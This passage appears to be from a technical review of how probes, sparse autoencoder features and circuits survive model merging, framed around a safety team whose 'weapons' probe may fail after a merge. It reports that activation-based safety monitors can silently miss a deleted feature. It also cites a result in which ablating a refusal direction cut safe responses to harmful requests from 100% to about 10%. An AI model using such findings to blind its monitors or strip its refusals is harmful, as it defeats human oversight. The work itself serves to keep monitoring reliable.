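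Yang and colleagues then tried to correct the activations. For each task, they trained a small module that estimates the error in the merge's last-layer activation and subtracts it, to bring the activation closer to the parent's on the same image. On satellite images, this cut the bias of the task arithmetic merge from 0.30 to 0.13, and average accuracy over the eight tasks rose from 69.1% to 80.9%. The module's only input is the merge's own activation, so much of the information that seemed lost was still there, in a form that the task's classifier could not use. The same would be true if the safety team's frozen probe failed and a refitted one worked. The researchers trained the modules on the test images, though without the labels, so some of the gain may not carry over to new images.

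*Surgery V2*, a follow-up by Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), measured the bias at every layer and found that it grows with depth. In a task arithmetic merge, it reached 0.22 at the last layer. Correcting only that layer reduced it to 0.12, and correcting every layer reduced it to 0.06. Making the last-layer correction module twenty times larger raised accuracy to 85.8%, and enlarging it further added almost nothing, whereas correcting every layer gave 88.6%. The growth in bias with depth suggests that a probe on an early layer is more likely to survive a merge than one near the output. But the measure is not scaled by activation size, so some of the growth may only mean that deeper activations are larger.

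Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SE-Merging*, asked which parent a merge resembles most on a given input. They again merged eight vision models, adding each task vector at 0.3 strength, and compared the result with eight models that each contained a single task vector, also at 0.3. In the deepest layers, the merge was almost always closest to the model for the image's own task. Given a traffic sign, it behaves roughly as if it held mainly the traffic-sign vector. This is close to the separation condition that Kumar and colleagues cite, but it shows only which model is closest, not how close it is. Each comparison model also has just 30% of its parent's change from fine-tuning, so a feature could be far weaker in the merge than in the real parent and still pass this test.

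### Merged activations as a mix of the parents'

A merge that lies some distance from both parents could be anywhere. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, found that it usually lies close to the straight line between them. Two fine-tunes of one base satisfy Cross-Task Linearity if, at every layer $l$ and for every share $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

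$$f^{(l)}\big(\alpha\theta_A+(1-\alpha)\theta_B\big)\approx \alpha f^{(l)}(\theta_A)+(1-\alpha)f^{(l)}(\theta_B)$$

Zhou and colleagues compared the activations of a merged model with the average of its two parents' activations, using small image classifiers, vision transformers and T5 language models. The cosine similarity between the two and the ratio of their lengths were both close to 1, even where the parents' activations clearly differed. The parents did not need linear mode connectivity, which models fine-tuned for different tasks often lack because their losses on any one task are quite different. They caution that this match may not hold for arbitrary networks. Their analysis links it to a flat loss landscape and a short distance between the parents' weights.

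If Cross-Task Linearity held exactly, the averaging rule for a probe on a single linear layer would apply at every layer of the network. The property therefore supports the prediction that a feature only one parent learned drops to about half strength in an even merge.

The approximation can also be close even when a feature has been lost. If two vectors of equal length have a cosine of 0.95, the component of one perpendicular to the other is still about 31% of its length. A single feature usually contributes much less than that. Suppose an activation has length 100 and the "weapons" feature contributes 3 of it, at right angles to the rest. A merge that deletes only this feature moves the activation by 3% and leaves the cosine above 0.999. Another merge might add 20 units in a direction that no probe reads. This would move the activation much further, but the team's alarm would work exactly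 as before.

### When merges collapse

Distance is more useful for predicting whether a merge will work. *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (2026) examines merged models that lose much of what their parents could do. Cao, Ran and colleagues fine-tuned eight language models from the Llama, Qwen and T5 families on eight tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests. They then merged each model's eight fine-tuned versions by linear averaging, task arithmetic, TIES, DARE and SLERP. They also merged 25 random groups of eight LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B.

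Merges made with methods other than DARE lost between 13% and 34% of their parents' accuracy on average, while DARE merges lost up to 66%. Losses varied widely between tasks. In the linear average of the Qwen2.5-7B fine-tunes, accuracy on judging the sentiment of film reviews fell from 96.0% to 94.5%, but on WNLI, a test of what pronouns refer to, it fell from 78.9% to 19.7%. About two thirds of the adapter groups had at least one task that lost more than 30%. The task had a highly significant effect on the loss and the merging method did not, although DARE did much worse than the other methods on most models.

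A model whose accuracy collapses in this way may still contain the information needed to answer correctly. WNLI has only two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. A model that scores 19.7% must often give the wrong answer or reply in a form the scorer does not accept. Cao and colleagues did not test whether a refitted probe could still find the right answer in the activations.

To find out what predicts collapse, Cao and colleagues merged all 28 pairs of the Qwen2.5-3B fine-tunes. Four measures of conflict between the parents' weights, such as how often their changes had opposite signs, had no significant correlation with the loss for any method. The distance between the parents' last-layer activations correlated significantly with the loss for every method except DARE. They measured this distance before merging, on just five examples per task, so the check takes little compute.

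Their table gives p-values rather than correlations, but if each pair counts as one data point, the significant values (0.001 to 0.006) correspond to correlations of about 0.5 to 0.6. The best weight measure reaches about 0.33. The activation distance is therefore the better predictor, but accounts for only about a quarter to a third of the variation. The 28 pairs are also drawn from the same eight models, so they are not independent. A small intervention adds some support. In one group of adapters, the task furthest from the others had lost 71% under TIES. When Cao and colleagues replaced it with closer tasks, the worst loss in the group fell to 18% in one version and 19% in another.

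### A limit on how close a merge can stay

Cao and colleagues also prove a theorem about this distance. Let $\Delta^2$ be the largest mean squared distance between any two parents' activations at a given layer, and let $D$ be the merge's mean squared distance from the parent it resembles least. If $D^*$ is the smallest $D$ that a merge can reach and $d$ is the number of entries in the activation, then

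$$\frac{\Delta^2}{4}\;\le\;D^*\;\le\;\frac{d}{2(d+1)}\,\Delta^2$$

The lower limit needs almost no assumptions. If two parents are a distance $\Delta$ apart, no point can be closer than $\Delta/2$ to both, whichever method produced it, so its squared distance to at least one parent is $\Delta^2/4$ or more. The proof shows only that some weighted average does at least as well as the right-hand expression, although the paper's introduction presents that expression as a limit no merge can beat. The lower limit of $\Delta^2/4$ is not always achievable. With three parents at equal distances $\Delta$ from one another, the best possible value is $\Delta^2/3$.

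The upper limit depends on a stronger assumption, that averaging weights averages activations exactly. Cao and colleagues derive this from linear mode connectivity, but that property concerns the loss and does not imply exact averaging of activations. The proof requires an exact form of Cross-Task Linearity, and the experiments support only an approximate one. The proof also uses different mixing coefficients for each input, whereas a merge has one fixed set. Treating each parent's activations on all inputs together as a single point closes this gap, provided there are at most $d+1$ parents.

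The theorem explains why the correction modules for vision models could do what merging alone could not. Each module served one task, so whoever ran the model had to specify which parent the merged model should imitate. Without that information, one activation has to stand in for several different ones. But the theorem limits only the distance between activations, and does not establish how much of it a task can tolerate or whether it lies along a direction that matters to the team.

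### Predicting collapse from the weights alone

Cao and colleagues' results might suggest that weights are of little use for predicting collapse. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, found a measure of the weights that works fairly well. At each weight $i$, they compute the variance of the $K$ parents' changes, after scaling the task vectors to equal length:

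$$V_i=\frac1K\sum_{k}\tau_{k,i}^2-\Big(\frac1K\sum_{k}\tau_{k,i}\Big)^2$$

Changes of +0.4 and −0.4 have a variance of 0.16, while two changes of +0.4 have a variance of zero. The score for a merge of $K$ parents is $c\sqrt{\bar V/K}$, where $\bar V$ is the average variance and $c$ is the factor that multiplies the averaged task vector before it is added to the base. The default is $c=1/K$. With two parents, averaging halves each change and $c$ halves it again, so each change is added at a quarter of its scaled size.

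Lee and colleagues tested 22 merges of two to eight parents from four model families. Seven were destructive, meaning they scored more than 10 points below the base model on six benchmarks or had a very high perplexity. The other 15 were harmless by this standard, though a merge can match the base and still have lost most of what its parents learned. The score exceeded a fixed threshold for five of the seven destructive merges and none of the harmless ones. They predicted 14 of the outcomes before evaluating the merges and got 12 right. For one of the correct predictions, they made the two parents themselves by further pre-training one base model separately on Japanese web text and on medical abstracts. The merge scored 35.8 points, down from the base's 56.1.

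These results conflict less with those of Cao and colleagues than they seem to. Every weight measure Cao and colleagues tried is a ratio or a cosine, which removes the absolute size of the changes, while Lee and colleagues' score keeps it. Lee and colleagues also found that sign disagreement, the conflict that TIES is meant to resolve, predicted merge outcomes in the opposite direction from the one expected. The overall size of the changes separated destructive from harmless merges almost as well as the variance did.

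Size may also explain one of the two failures. A merge of Qwen's coding model with its own chat version had a very low score but lost 29 points. The parents are closely related, so their task vectors are similar and the variance is small, but the merge still moves the base a long way in the direction they share. The merged model ends up roughly halfway between the base and a model with heavy further pre-training, and there may be no low-loss path between those two.

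Lee and colleagues also propose a repair called PRISM. It averages the task vectors, sets the smaller entries of the average to zero and shrinks the rest, with a cut-off that depends on the variance in each layer. In a merge of Qwen2.5-7B's mathematics and coding models, PRISM kept about 0.1% of the entries it could change. The merged model averaged 67.8 on the benchmarks, compared with 49.5 for plain averaging and 68.0 for the base model. With PRISM, all five merges above the threshold returned to about the base model's level.

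PRISM's merged model keeps little of its parents, which matters for persistence. PRISM's update was 2.2% as long as the plain average, and shrinking the plain average to that length scored 68.1. PRISM slightly beat the base on coding tests, so it kept something useful from the parents. But it scored 30.2% on a set of competition mathematics problems, while the mathematics parent scored 53.6%. Lee and colleagues did not measure activations, but probes and dictionaries trained on the base would probably work better on a model this close to it than those trained on either parent.

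### Following the cross-term through the network

If overly large changes can explain collapse, the interaction between parents may matter less than the term "interference" implies. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (Zhu, 2026) tested this by isolating and removing the cross-term. Zhu trained LoRA adapters on Qwen2.5-1.5B for six tasks (mathematics, code, instruction following, safety, summarisation and translation), with three training runs per task, and merged them by adding their task vectors to the base. Most of the experiments merge two tasks, so they are merges of several parents and not adapter merges in the narrow sense. Zhu fixed 81 predictions in advance and reports both the failures and the successes.

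Each measurement takes four runs of one prompt: the base ($h^{00}$), the base with each task vector alone ($h^{A0}$ and $h^{0B}$) and the merge ($h^{AB}$). At the entry to each block (one of the model's 28 repeated layers), the cross-term is

$$I=h^{AB}-h^{A0}-h^{0B}+h^{00}$$

Suppose the activation along some direction is 1 in the base model, 3 in the model with task vector A and 2 in the model with task vector B. Separately, the task vectors add 2 and 1, so without interaction the activation in the merged model would be 4. If it is 4.5, the cross-term is 0.5.

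A block can pass on a cross-term it receives or create a new one. To tell these apart, Zhu fed all four versions of a block the same artificial input, the activation the merge would have had without any interaction. The block must have created any cross-term that came out. Zhu then ran the merged block on this input and on its actual input, and the difference between the two outputs was the part carried forward. About 69% of the flux, meaning the total size of these contributions, came from earlier blocks. In the second half of the network, each block also enlarged the cross-term it received by about 8%. Llama-3.2-1B showed a similar pattern, with 65% carried forward.

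The calculation subtracts four nearly equal activations, which makes it sensitive to rounding. In the 16-bit format that most language models run in, rounding error made up 75% to 90% of the newly created cross-term. Anyone repeating the measurement should use 32-bit arithmetic.

### Erasing the cross-term

Zhu next subtracted $I$ from the merge's activation at one block and let the rest of the network run as usual. To measure the effect on the output, Zhu used a ratio:

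$$R=\frac{\text{distance between the merge's next-token probabilities and the no-interaction prediction}}{\text{distance between the merge's next-token probabilities and the base's}}$$

In a merge of the code and safety tasks, erasing the cross-term removed about 19% of this expressed interference, averaged over five depths. Changes of the same size in other directions made the interference worse, so the cross-term's direction matters, not only its length. Erasing the cross-term removed almost no interference in a merge of code and mathematics.

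The 19% is an average over erasures at very different depths. When Zhu erased the cross-term at block 3 or 8, later blocks rebuilt it to at least 99% of its original length and in almost exactly the same direction. The output hardly changed. After erasure at block 20, it grew back to 84% of its original length. At block 25, few blocks were left to rebuild it, and erasure removed 56% of the expressed interference. The merged weights therefore keep producing the cross-term as long as the separate effects of A and B are present, rather than storing it in one place. Patching an activation early in a merged model may likewise have no visible effect on the output, even if the activation mattered, because later blocks can restore what the patch removed.

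These two-task merges worked almost as well as their parents, so they had little damage to repair. To cause a collapse, Zhu merged all six tasks at 1.5 times their normal strength, and the average score on code prompts fell from about 0.91 to 0.42. Erasing the whole cross-term at block 25, the deepest point tested, left the code score unchanged in all three training runs. Zhu then removed the interaction at every position in the prompt and throughout generation, and the model still scored only 0.25 to 0.39. A Qwen2.5-7B merge of three tasks at double strength recovered at most 4% of its loss. Reducing the strength of the task vectors did help, which suggests that the damage comes from the vectors' individual effects adding up when there are too many vectors or they are too strong.

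In the six-task merge, however, erasing the cross-term at block 8 recovered about 30% of the loss in two training runs and made the third worse. Zhu had excluded that block from the main test in advance, expecting the cross-term to grow back. Removing only a quarter of the interaction at every position also raised the code score in all three runs, though the output then matched the code parent's text less well. The cross-term in this merge was up to about twice as long as the activation, so erasing it puts the network in a state it would never normally reach. Still, none of the full erasures met the standard for repair that Zhu had set beforehand.

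This affects how to interpret Cross-Task Linearity, because even if every parent's contribution adds perfectly, the later layers may not be able to use the resulting activation. The merged model can then lose a behaviour even though the features it depended on are present at the predicted strengths.

Zhu also compared four ways of merging the same six task vectors at this strength.

| Method | Code score | Representation bias | Expressed interference $R$ |
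|---|---|---|---|
| TIES | 0.84 | 26.7 | 0.93 |
| Trimming only | 0.73 | 31.2 | 0.77 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.42 | 38.1 | 0.64 |
| DARE | 0.18 | 44.7 | 0.68 |

Representation bias ranks the four methods correctly, while expressed interference ranks them in nearly the reverse order. The bias values are on a different scale from those for the vision models because Zhu did not divide by the number of entries. At 7 billion weights, representation bias again ranked the methods correctly, and expressed interference no longer reversed the order, though only one of three training runs met Zhu's definition of collapse. Rankings of four methods are coarse, but these are consistent with Cao and colleagues' claim that distances between activations carry some information about collapse.

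### How an instruction template hides interference

Prompt format can also mislead a tester. Zhu ran the same 60 code prompts as plain text and inside the Alpaca template, a standard wrapper that introduces the text as an instruction. With the template, the blocks created a cross-term 1.7 to 1.8 times as large, but expressed interference at the output fell from 6.9% to 0.3%.

$R$ fell mostly because its denominator grew. The adapters had learned their tasks in this kind of format, so the template brought out their full effect and made the distance between the merge's output and the base's about 13 times as large as for plain prompts. The interaction did not shrink, but it became tiny relative to that distance. Two other instruction templates had a similar effect. Neither a neutral prefix of the same length nor the model's own chat format, which the adapters had not seen in training, consistently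 lowered $R$.

Zhu found this masking only in merges of two tasks. With the template, $R$ rose from 0.003 for two tasks to 0.20 for four and 0.82 for six. A team that tests a two-parent merge only through its usual template could therefore see clean outputs even though the activations its monitor reads have changed more than they would for plain text. The team should record activations both in the format customers will use and in plain text.

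### From whole activations to one feature

Zhu and Cao and colleagues measured whole activations, which is enough to rank merges or to warn of a collapse. For a particular probe, the team can use the same four runs and look only along the direction that the probe reads. If $s$ is the probe's score $w\cdot h+b$ in each of the four models, the offsets cancel and

$$s^{AB}-s^{A0}-s^{0B}+s^{00}=w\cdot I$$

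Suppose the weapons probe scores a harmless chemistry question at −2 in the base, −1 with task vector A and −0.5 with task vector B. Without interaction, the merge would score 0.5, which is above an alarm threshold of zero and would cause a false alarm. A cross-term of −1 along $w$ would lower the score to −0.5 and prevent the false alarm, while one of +1 would raise it to 1.5. A cross-term of any length at right angles to $w$ would leave the score at 0.5. The calculation requires both task vectors, so the team needs the parents as well as the merge. It also covers only the frozen probe's score, so it does not replace refitting the probe or patching the activation.

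## Tracking sparse autoencoder features from parents to merged model

The safety team cannot tell from how far a merge's activations have moved whether its "weapons" feature is still there. That requires following individual features from the parents into the merged model. *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging* (Horn and Elliott, 2024) does this for a small merge of two parents. The paper appeared at a workshop in 2025 and, as of December 2026, seems to be the only study that tracks sparse autoencoder features into a merged model.

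### A merge of two one-layer models

Horn and Elliott used single-layer transformers, each of which takes about ten hours to train on one GPU. They trained the base model on equal amounts of English text (the BabyLM corpus) and Python code. They then fine-tuned one copy on Lua, another programming language, and a second copy on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Finally, they merged these two parents using SLERP.

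They tested points along the arc from the Lua parent to the TinyStories parent and chose $t = 58\%$, where the merged model predicted Lua and stories equally well. On each parent's own material, its accuracy was about 20% below that parent's and about 20% above the base model's. TIES and the other methods they tried did worse. The merged model had lost a good part of what its parents had learned, so the study may show more damage than a successful merge of large models would.

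Each of the four models had its own sparse autoencoder, which took as input the activations of the 1,024 neurons in the layer's feed-forward part (which processes each token separately). Each autoencoder had 16 features per neuron, or 16,384 in total, and was trained on 15 million tokens sampled from all the datasets that had gone into its model.

Separately trained autoencoders number their features arbitrarily, so feature 500 in one has nothing to do with feature 500 in another. Horn and Elliott matched features by when they fire. They ran 3 million tokens through both models, recorded the strength $z$ of every feature on every token, and counted feature $i$ of the parent as persisting if some feature $j$ of the child met the condition

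$$\mathrm{corr}\big(z_i^{\text{parent}},\,z_j^{\text{child}}\big) > 0.8$$

They chose the 0.8 cutoff after inspecting pairs by hand. The correlation tests persistence in the third sense, that the feature fires on the same inputs. It cannot detect weakening because it ignores scale. A feature that fires on the same tokens at half strength still has a correlation of 1 with the original. The prediction that a feature learned by only one parent drops to about half strength therefore remains untested.

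### How many features survived

In the base model, 959 features (5.9% of the dictionary) had a match in at least one of the two parents. In the merged model, 1,210 features (7.4%) did. Of these 1,210, 729 trace back to features that first appeared during fine-tuning and 481 to features that the base model already had.

Taken at face value, the results suggest that more than 90% of the merged model's features are new. But fine-tuning alone seems to have disrupted features just as much, since about 94% of the base model's features had no match in either parent.

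If matches are roughly one to one, parent features that had already survived fine-tuning were at least ten times as likely to survive the merge as other parent features. The two parents have 32,768 features between them, of which between 959 and 1,918 came from the base model, depending on how many base features survived in both parents. Of these, 481 (25% to 50%) reached the merged model. Only 729 of the other 31,000 or so (about 2%) did.

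That fits the prediction that features inherited from the base model are more likely to survive merging than features only one parent learned. It also fits a more mundane explanation, in which autoencoders find some features every time they are trained and others only by chance. The features found every time would then keep matching regardless of how merging changed the model.

Horn and Elliott used GPT-4 Turbo to explain the surviving features. Of those that passed from the base through the Lua parent to the merge, 20% track punctuation and 5% track formatting such as indentation and line breaks. Most of the features that lasted from base to merge relate to code. None of the listed features resembles a "weapons" feature, and a one-layer model trained on this data probably has none.

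### An assignment feature and an exception feature

One feature in the base model fires where code assigns a value to a variable, as in `x = 5`. Horn and Elliott found a counterpart in each of the other three models, with an average correlation of 85.1% among the four. They also scored how closely each version is tied to the equals sign, and got similar scores of 7.53 in the base, 6.58 in the Lua parent, 7.64 in the TinyStories parent and 7.19 in the merge. The feature persisted even after fine-tuning on children's stories, where it isn't useful.

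This is their clearest case of persistence, and it is only five points above the threshold. If they had required a correlation of 0.9, they would have recorded the assignment feature as lost. The totals of 959 and 1,210 presumably also depend heavily on the threshold.

The second case is a feature that fires on `except`, the Python keyword for handling errors. The closest feature in the Lua parent correlates with it at only 40.81% and is seven times as active on other tokens. Lua has no `except` clauses, so it makes sense that the feature disappeared, but this happened during fine-tuning, before any merging. Neither case study shows a parent's feature being lost in the merge.

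### Two autoencoders trained on one model

A missing match shows that merging removed a feature only if the merged model's autoencoder would have found that feature had it still been there. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested how often a second autoencoder finds the same features when the model has not changed. They trained autoencoders on the same model and the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of the same feature in the other dictionary, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each.

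Only 30% of features were shared between training runs for an autoencoder with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for one with about 33,000 features on the much smaller Pythia 160M. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of one autoencoder's features appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these features had good explanations, so a feature with a clear label may still not appear in a second run.

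The unmatched features may not matter much individually. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature had a 75% chance of reappearing in another run, but most features reappeared either nearly always or hardly ever. Deleting unstable features from the reconstruction barely harmed GPT-2's predictions, but deleting far fewer stable ones harmed them much more.

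Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features collectively occupy much the same region of activation space in every run. Different runs seem to divide the same information in different ways, much as different pairs of axes can describe the same plane. If so, a feature without a match may have disappeared from the dictionary while the information remained in the model, where a refitted probe could still find it.

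It is hard to say how far this accounts for Horn and Elliott's low numbers. The amount of training data is one reason to suspect that it contributes. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens, all on the same model, Gemma 2 2B. With 5 million tokens, 2% of features had a close match in the large run, and with 50 million, 29% did. The autoencoders reconstructed activations well long before their features stabilised. Horn and Elliott used 15 million tokens, towards the bottom of that range, although their models are far smaller and may need less. Their autoencoders were also trained on different mixtures of text. For example, the merged model's autoencoder was trained partly on children's stories, unlike the Lua parent's.

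However, Horn and Elliott used the older ReLU autoencoders, which Paulo and Belrose found more stable across seeds than the newer TopK type, which keeps only the $k$ strongest features for each token. Paulo and Belrose also cite earlier work in which small ReLU autoencoders shared more than 90% of their features on GPT-2.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about TopK in *Position*. They argue that researchers should routinely measure consistency between runs, and they report an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features of TopK autoencoders on language models. This result is closer to Paulo and Belrose's 30% than it looks, because it is an average, not a share of features. If 60% of the features matched perfectly and the rest had a similarity of 0.5, the average would also be 0.80.

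Horn and Elliott's study lacks a control on an unchanged model. They could have trained a second autoencoder on the Lua parent, with a new seed and the text mixture used for the merge, and counted how many features correlated above 0.8 with those of the first. If about 8% had matched, the merge would have lost almost nothing that this method can detect, whereas a 90% match would have shown that most of the features really changed. They write that their features correlate less well than those of two similar transformers trained on identical data would, but give no figure for that comparison. Published results for unchanged models range from a few per cent to over 90%, so they can't be used to correct the 7.4%.

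### When a shared seed creates matches

Matching can also make features look more durable than they are. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) studied pruning, which shrinks a model by setting some of its weights to zero. Pruning involves no second parent, but it raises the same question of whether features survive a change to the weights. They trained new autoencoders on the original and pruned models and counted pairs of features that were each other's nearest neighbours, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

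Borobia and colleagues found that two autoencoders trained on the same model with different seeds matched on only 1.1% to 3.9% of features, while autoencoders trained on the original Gemma 3 1B and a version with 30% of its weights removed matched on 67%. The second comparison probably produced more matches because both autoencoders used seed 0, so each feature started out with the same direction in both. Borobia and colleagues take the gap as confirmation that they are measuring real effects of pruning. But Paulo and Belrose had already warned that a shared seed may explain other successful matches, because Google's Gemma Scope autoencoders all start from the same seed.

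The same flaw may explain their most surprising result, that rare features survive pruning better than common ones. After the smallest 30% of weights were removed from Gemma 3 1B, 76% of the rarest fifth of features survived, compared with 15% of the most common fifth. Training rarely updates a feature that rarely fires, so rare features may have stayed close to the starting directions both dictionaries shared. Gerasimov and colleagues compared dictionaries trained with different seeds and found that the unstable features fired less often. A weapons feature is likely to be rare in ordinary text, so the team should not count on rarity to protect it.

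If Horn and Elliott's four autoencoders shared a seed, their counts could be too high for this reason, as well as too low for the reasons above.

### Keeping the dictionary fixed

The team can avoid matching altogether by applying a parent's autoencoder, unchanged, to the new model. This tests persistence in the second sense, whether the old tool still reads the model. The usual score is the fraction of variance unexplained:

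$$\text{FVU}=\frac{\sum_x\lVert h(x)-\hat h(x)\rVert^2}{\sum_x\lVert h(x)-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $\hat h$ is the reconstructed activation and $\bar h$ is the average activation. A score of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and a score of 1 means the autoencoder does no better than always guessing the average. The evidence comes from pruned and fine-tuned models because nobody seems to have published this test for a model merged from several parents.

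Borobia and colleagues applied a Gemma Scope autoencoder to Gemma 3 1B before and after pruning it with Wanda, which removes the weights for which size multiplied by typical input is smallest. Removing half of the weights raised the autoencoder's unexplained variance only from 0.011 to 0.024. The researchers conclude that existing autoencoders remain usable after Wanda pruning, at least at moderate levels.

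How well an autoencoder reconstructs a model's activations is only loosely connected to how well the model predicts text. The pruned model's perplexity rose from 64 to 34,020, so it had almost lost the ability to predict text, but the autoencoder still accounted for 97.6% of the variance in its activations. The same pruning only about doubled Gemma 2 2B's perplexity, yet its unexplained variance rose by more than the first model's, from 0.267 to 0.373.

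One reason is that the score mostly reflects the largest components of the activation. In the earlier example, the "weapons" feature contributes 3 to an activation of length 100, so an autoencoder that missed the feature completely would leave only 0.09% more of the squared length unexplained.

Borobia and colleagues also tested the fourth sense of persistence, the causal role. They deleted features one at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The effects were almost the same for the 100 features that matched best between the original and pruned dictionaries as for the 100 that matched worst, differing by at most 1.2%. A shared seed may have determined which features matched well, so this result is weak evidence about the effects of pruning. It does show that a close match between directions doesn't indicate that the model relies on the feature.

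### Good reconstruction with different features

An autoencoder can also reconstruct an activation well using different features than it used for the original model. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found this in ordinary fine-tunes in *Feature Drift*. They trained TopK autoencoders on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and applied them to the chat versions, where reconstruction was only about 7% to 9% worse.

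They then looked at the tokens where the base and chat activations differed most, with a cosine below 0.9. These made up 13% to 17% of all tokens, depending on the layer. For each one they compared the set of features that fired in the base model with the set that fired in the chat model:

$$\text{IR}=\frac{\text{number of features that fire in both}}{\text{number that fire in at least one}}$$

The ratio ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Each autoencoder allows 100 features per token, so about 18 to 67 of them were the same. The reconstructions were closer to the chat activation than the base activation was, so they were not just imitations of the base activation.

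To study refusal in Gemma 2 2B, Galichin and colleagues picked out the 64 features that fire most strongly on harmful instructions compared with harmless ones, once in the base model and once in the chat model. Only 5 features appeared in both sets. They built a single direction from the chat model's 64 features and erased it from the chat model's activations, which lowered the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%. Erasing a direction built from the base model's 64 features lowered it only to about 70%.

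The features that control refusal were therefore already in the base model's dictionary, but most of them did not stand out on harmful requests in that model. A team labelling the dictionary on the base model would have had little reason to mark these features as relevant to safety. The team would also have missed the change if it had relied on unexplained variance, which was low.

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) measured the same kind of drift in Gemma 3 1B. Chopra fine-tuned four copies of the instruction-tuned model, one per task, and encoded each copy's activations with a frozen Gemma Scope autoencoder of 262,000 features. The table gives the cosine similarity between the activations before and after fine-tuning, and between the autoencoder's codes (its lists of feature strengths) before and after.

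| Fine-tuning task | Activations, layer 7 | Codes, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Codes, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Using software tools (50 examples) | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

At layer 22 of 26, the activations looked nearly unchanged, but the autoencoder codes had changed a lot. Chopra takes this as evidence that fine-tuning rewrites narrow parts of what the model represents. Some of this change may come from the autoencoder's own thresholds, which can set a feature to zero when it has weakened only slightly. But the safety team reads the codes, so the change affects its dictionary whatever the cause.

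In other fine-tunes, the changes are more concentrated. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the same autoencoder to Qwen2.5-7B before and after fine-tuning on 817 mathematics problems, and found that 100 features accounted for 25% of the total change. Zeroing the most-changed features damaged the model's mathematics much more than zeroing random ones, which suggests that these features were still related to mathematics after fine-tuning. However, Zhang and colleagues assume that each feature keeps its meaning, and Galichin and colleagues' refusal features suggest this may not always hold.

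### One dictionary for the base, the parents and the merge

A better test of a merge would train one dictionary on activations from the parents and the merged model together. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this for a single model in training, pooling activations from Qwen2.5-1.5B and its reinforcement learning checkpoints to train one shared autoencoder per layer. Each feature has the same direction at every checkpoint, so features don't need to be matched across checkpoints. Only about ten features changed substantially, mostly ones for formatting and solution layout.

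Du and colleagues also tested whether the strengthened features had a causal role. Adding these features' directions to the original model's activations raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the fully trained model.

For a merge, the pool would contain activations from the base, both parents and the merged model. Researchers could then compare a feature's strength across the four models and test the half-strength prediction, which Horn and Elliott's correlations could not do. A crosscoder, which learns one dictionary from the paired activations of two or more models, could serve the same purpose. Nobody appears to have tried either on a merge. *Escaping Low-Dimensional Overlap* (2026) describes a related method, but it applies autoencoders to task vectors to build a better merge, so their features are patterns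 in weight changes rather than activations.

Even with a shared dictionary, a feature that survives merging may appear to be lost. If merging rotates the feature's direction, the dictionary may contain one entry for the parent's version and another for the merged model's. The first entry would stop activating and the second would start, as if one feature had disappeared and a new one had appeared. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) reports that feature directions keep moving during training even after their meanings have formed, so such splits may be common.

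If the merge has turned many directions together, the team could try to turn them back. It would run the same texts through parent A and the merge, fit a linear map $P$ and an offset $p$ that carry the merge's activations $h_m$ onto the parent's, and apply the parent's encoder to the result:

$$z=\text{Encoder}_A(P\,h_m+p)$$

*Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) used maps like this to move autoencoders between smaller and larger models of the same family. The transferred autoencoders were better than random but clearly worse than ones trained on the larger model. Part of the shortfall came from the difference in size, because a small model's dictionary cannot span a larger activation space. That problem would not arise with a merged model, which is the same size as its parents, but no map can restore information lost in the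 merge.

The team could also train its existing autoencoder a little further on the merged model's activations. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* adapted an autoencoder from the base version of Mistral-7B to the chat version with 5 million activations. The adapted autoencoder was competitive with one trained from scratch on 800 million tokens, 160 times as much data. The team could therefore get an autoencoder for the merge with little data, but Ghosh and colleagues' results suggest that it would reconstruct activations well long before its individual features stabilized. The team would still have to read the texts on which its "weapons" feature now fires before trusting the old label.

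## Attention heads and circuits after merging

Researchers have to switch off or patch a model's components to learn whether those components keep their causal role after a merge (the fourth sense of persistence). As of December 2026, only one study seems to have done this for the attention heads of both a merged model and its parents. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) merged two small language models, each trained on a different safety task.

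### Two safety tasks in one model

Both parents are full fine-tunes of Gemma-3-1B-IT, Google's 1-billion-parameter chat model. One learned to grade medical prompts from the CARES benchmark on a harm scale from 0 to 3. The other learned to refuse jailbreaks (prompts that try to trick a model into giving harmful answers) from the WildJailbreak collection. Choudhary and colleagues merged the two at equal weight using four methods. The figures are percentages.

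| Model | Correct harm grades | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Grading parent | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Refusal parent | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Linear merge | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| SLERP merge | 12.9 | 81.2 | 80.5 |
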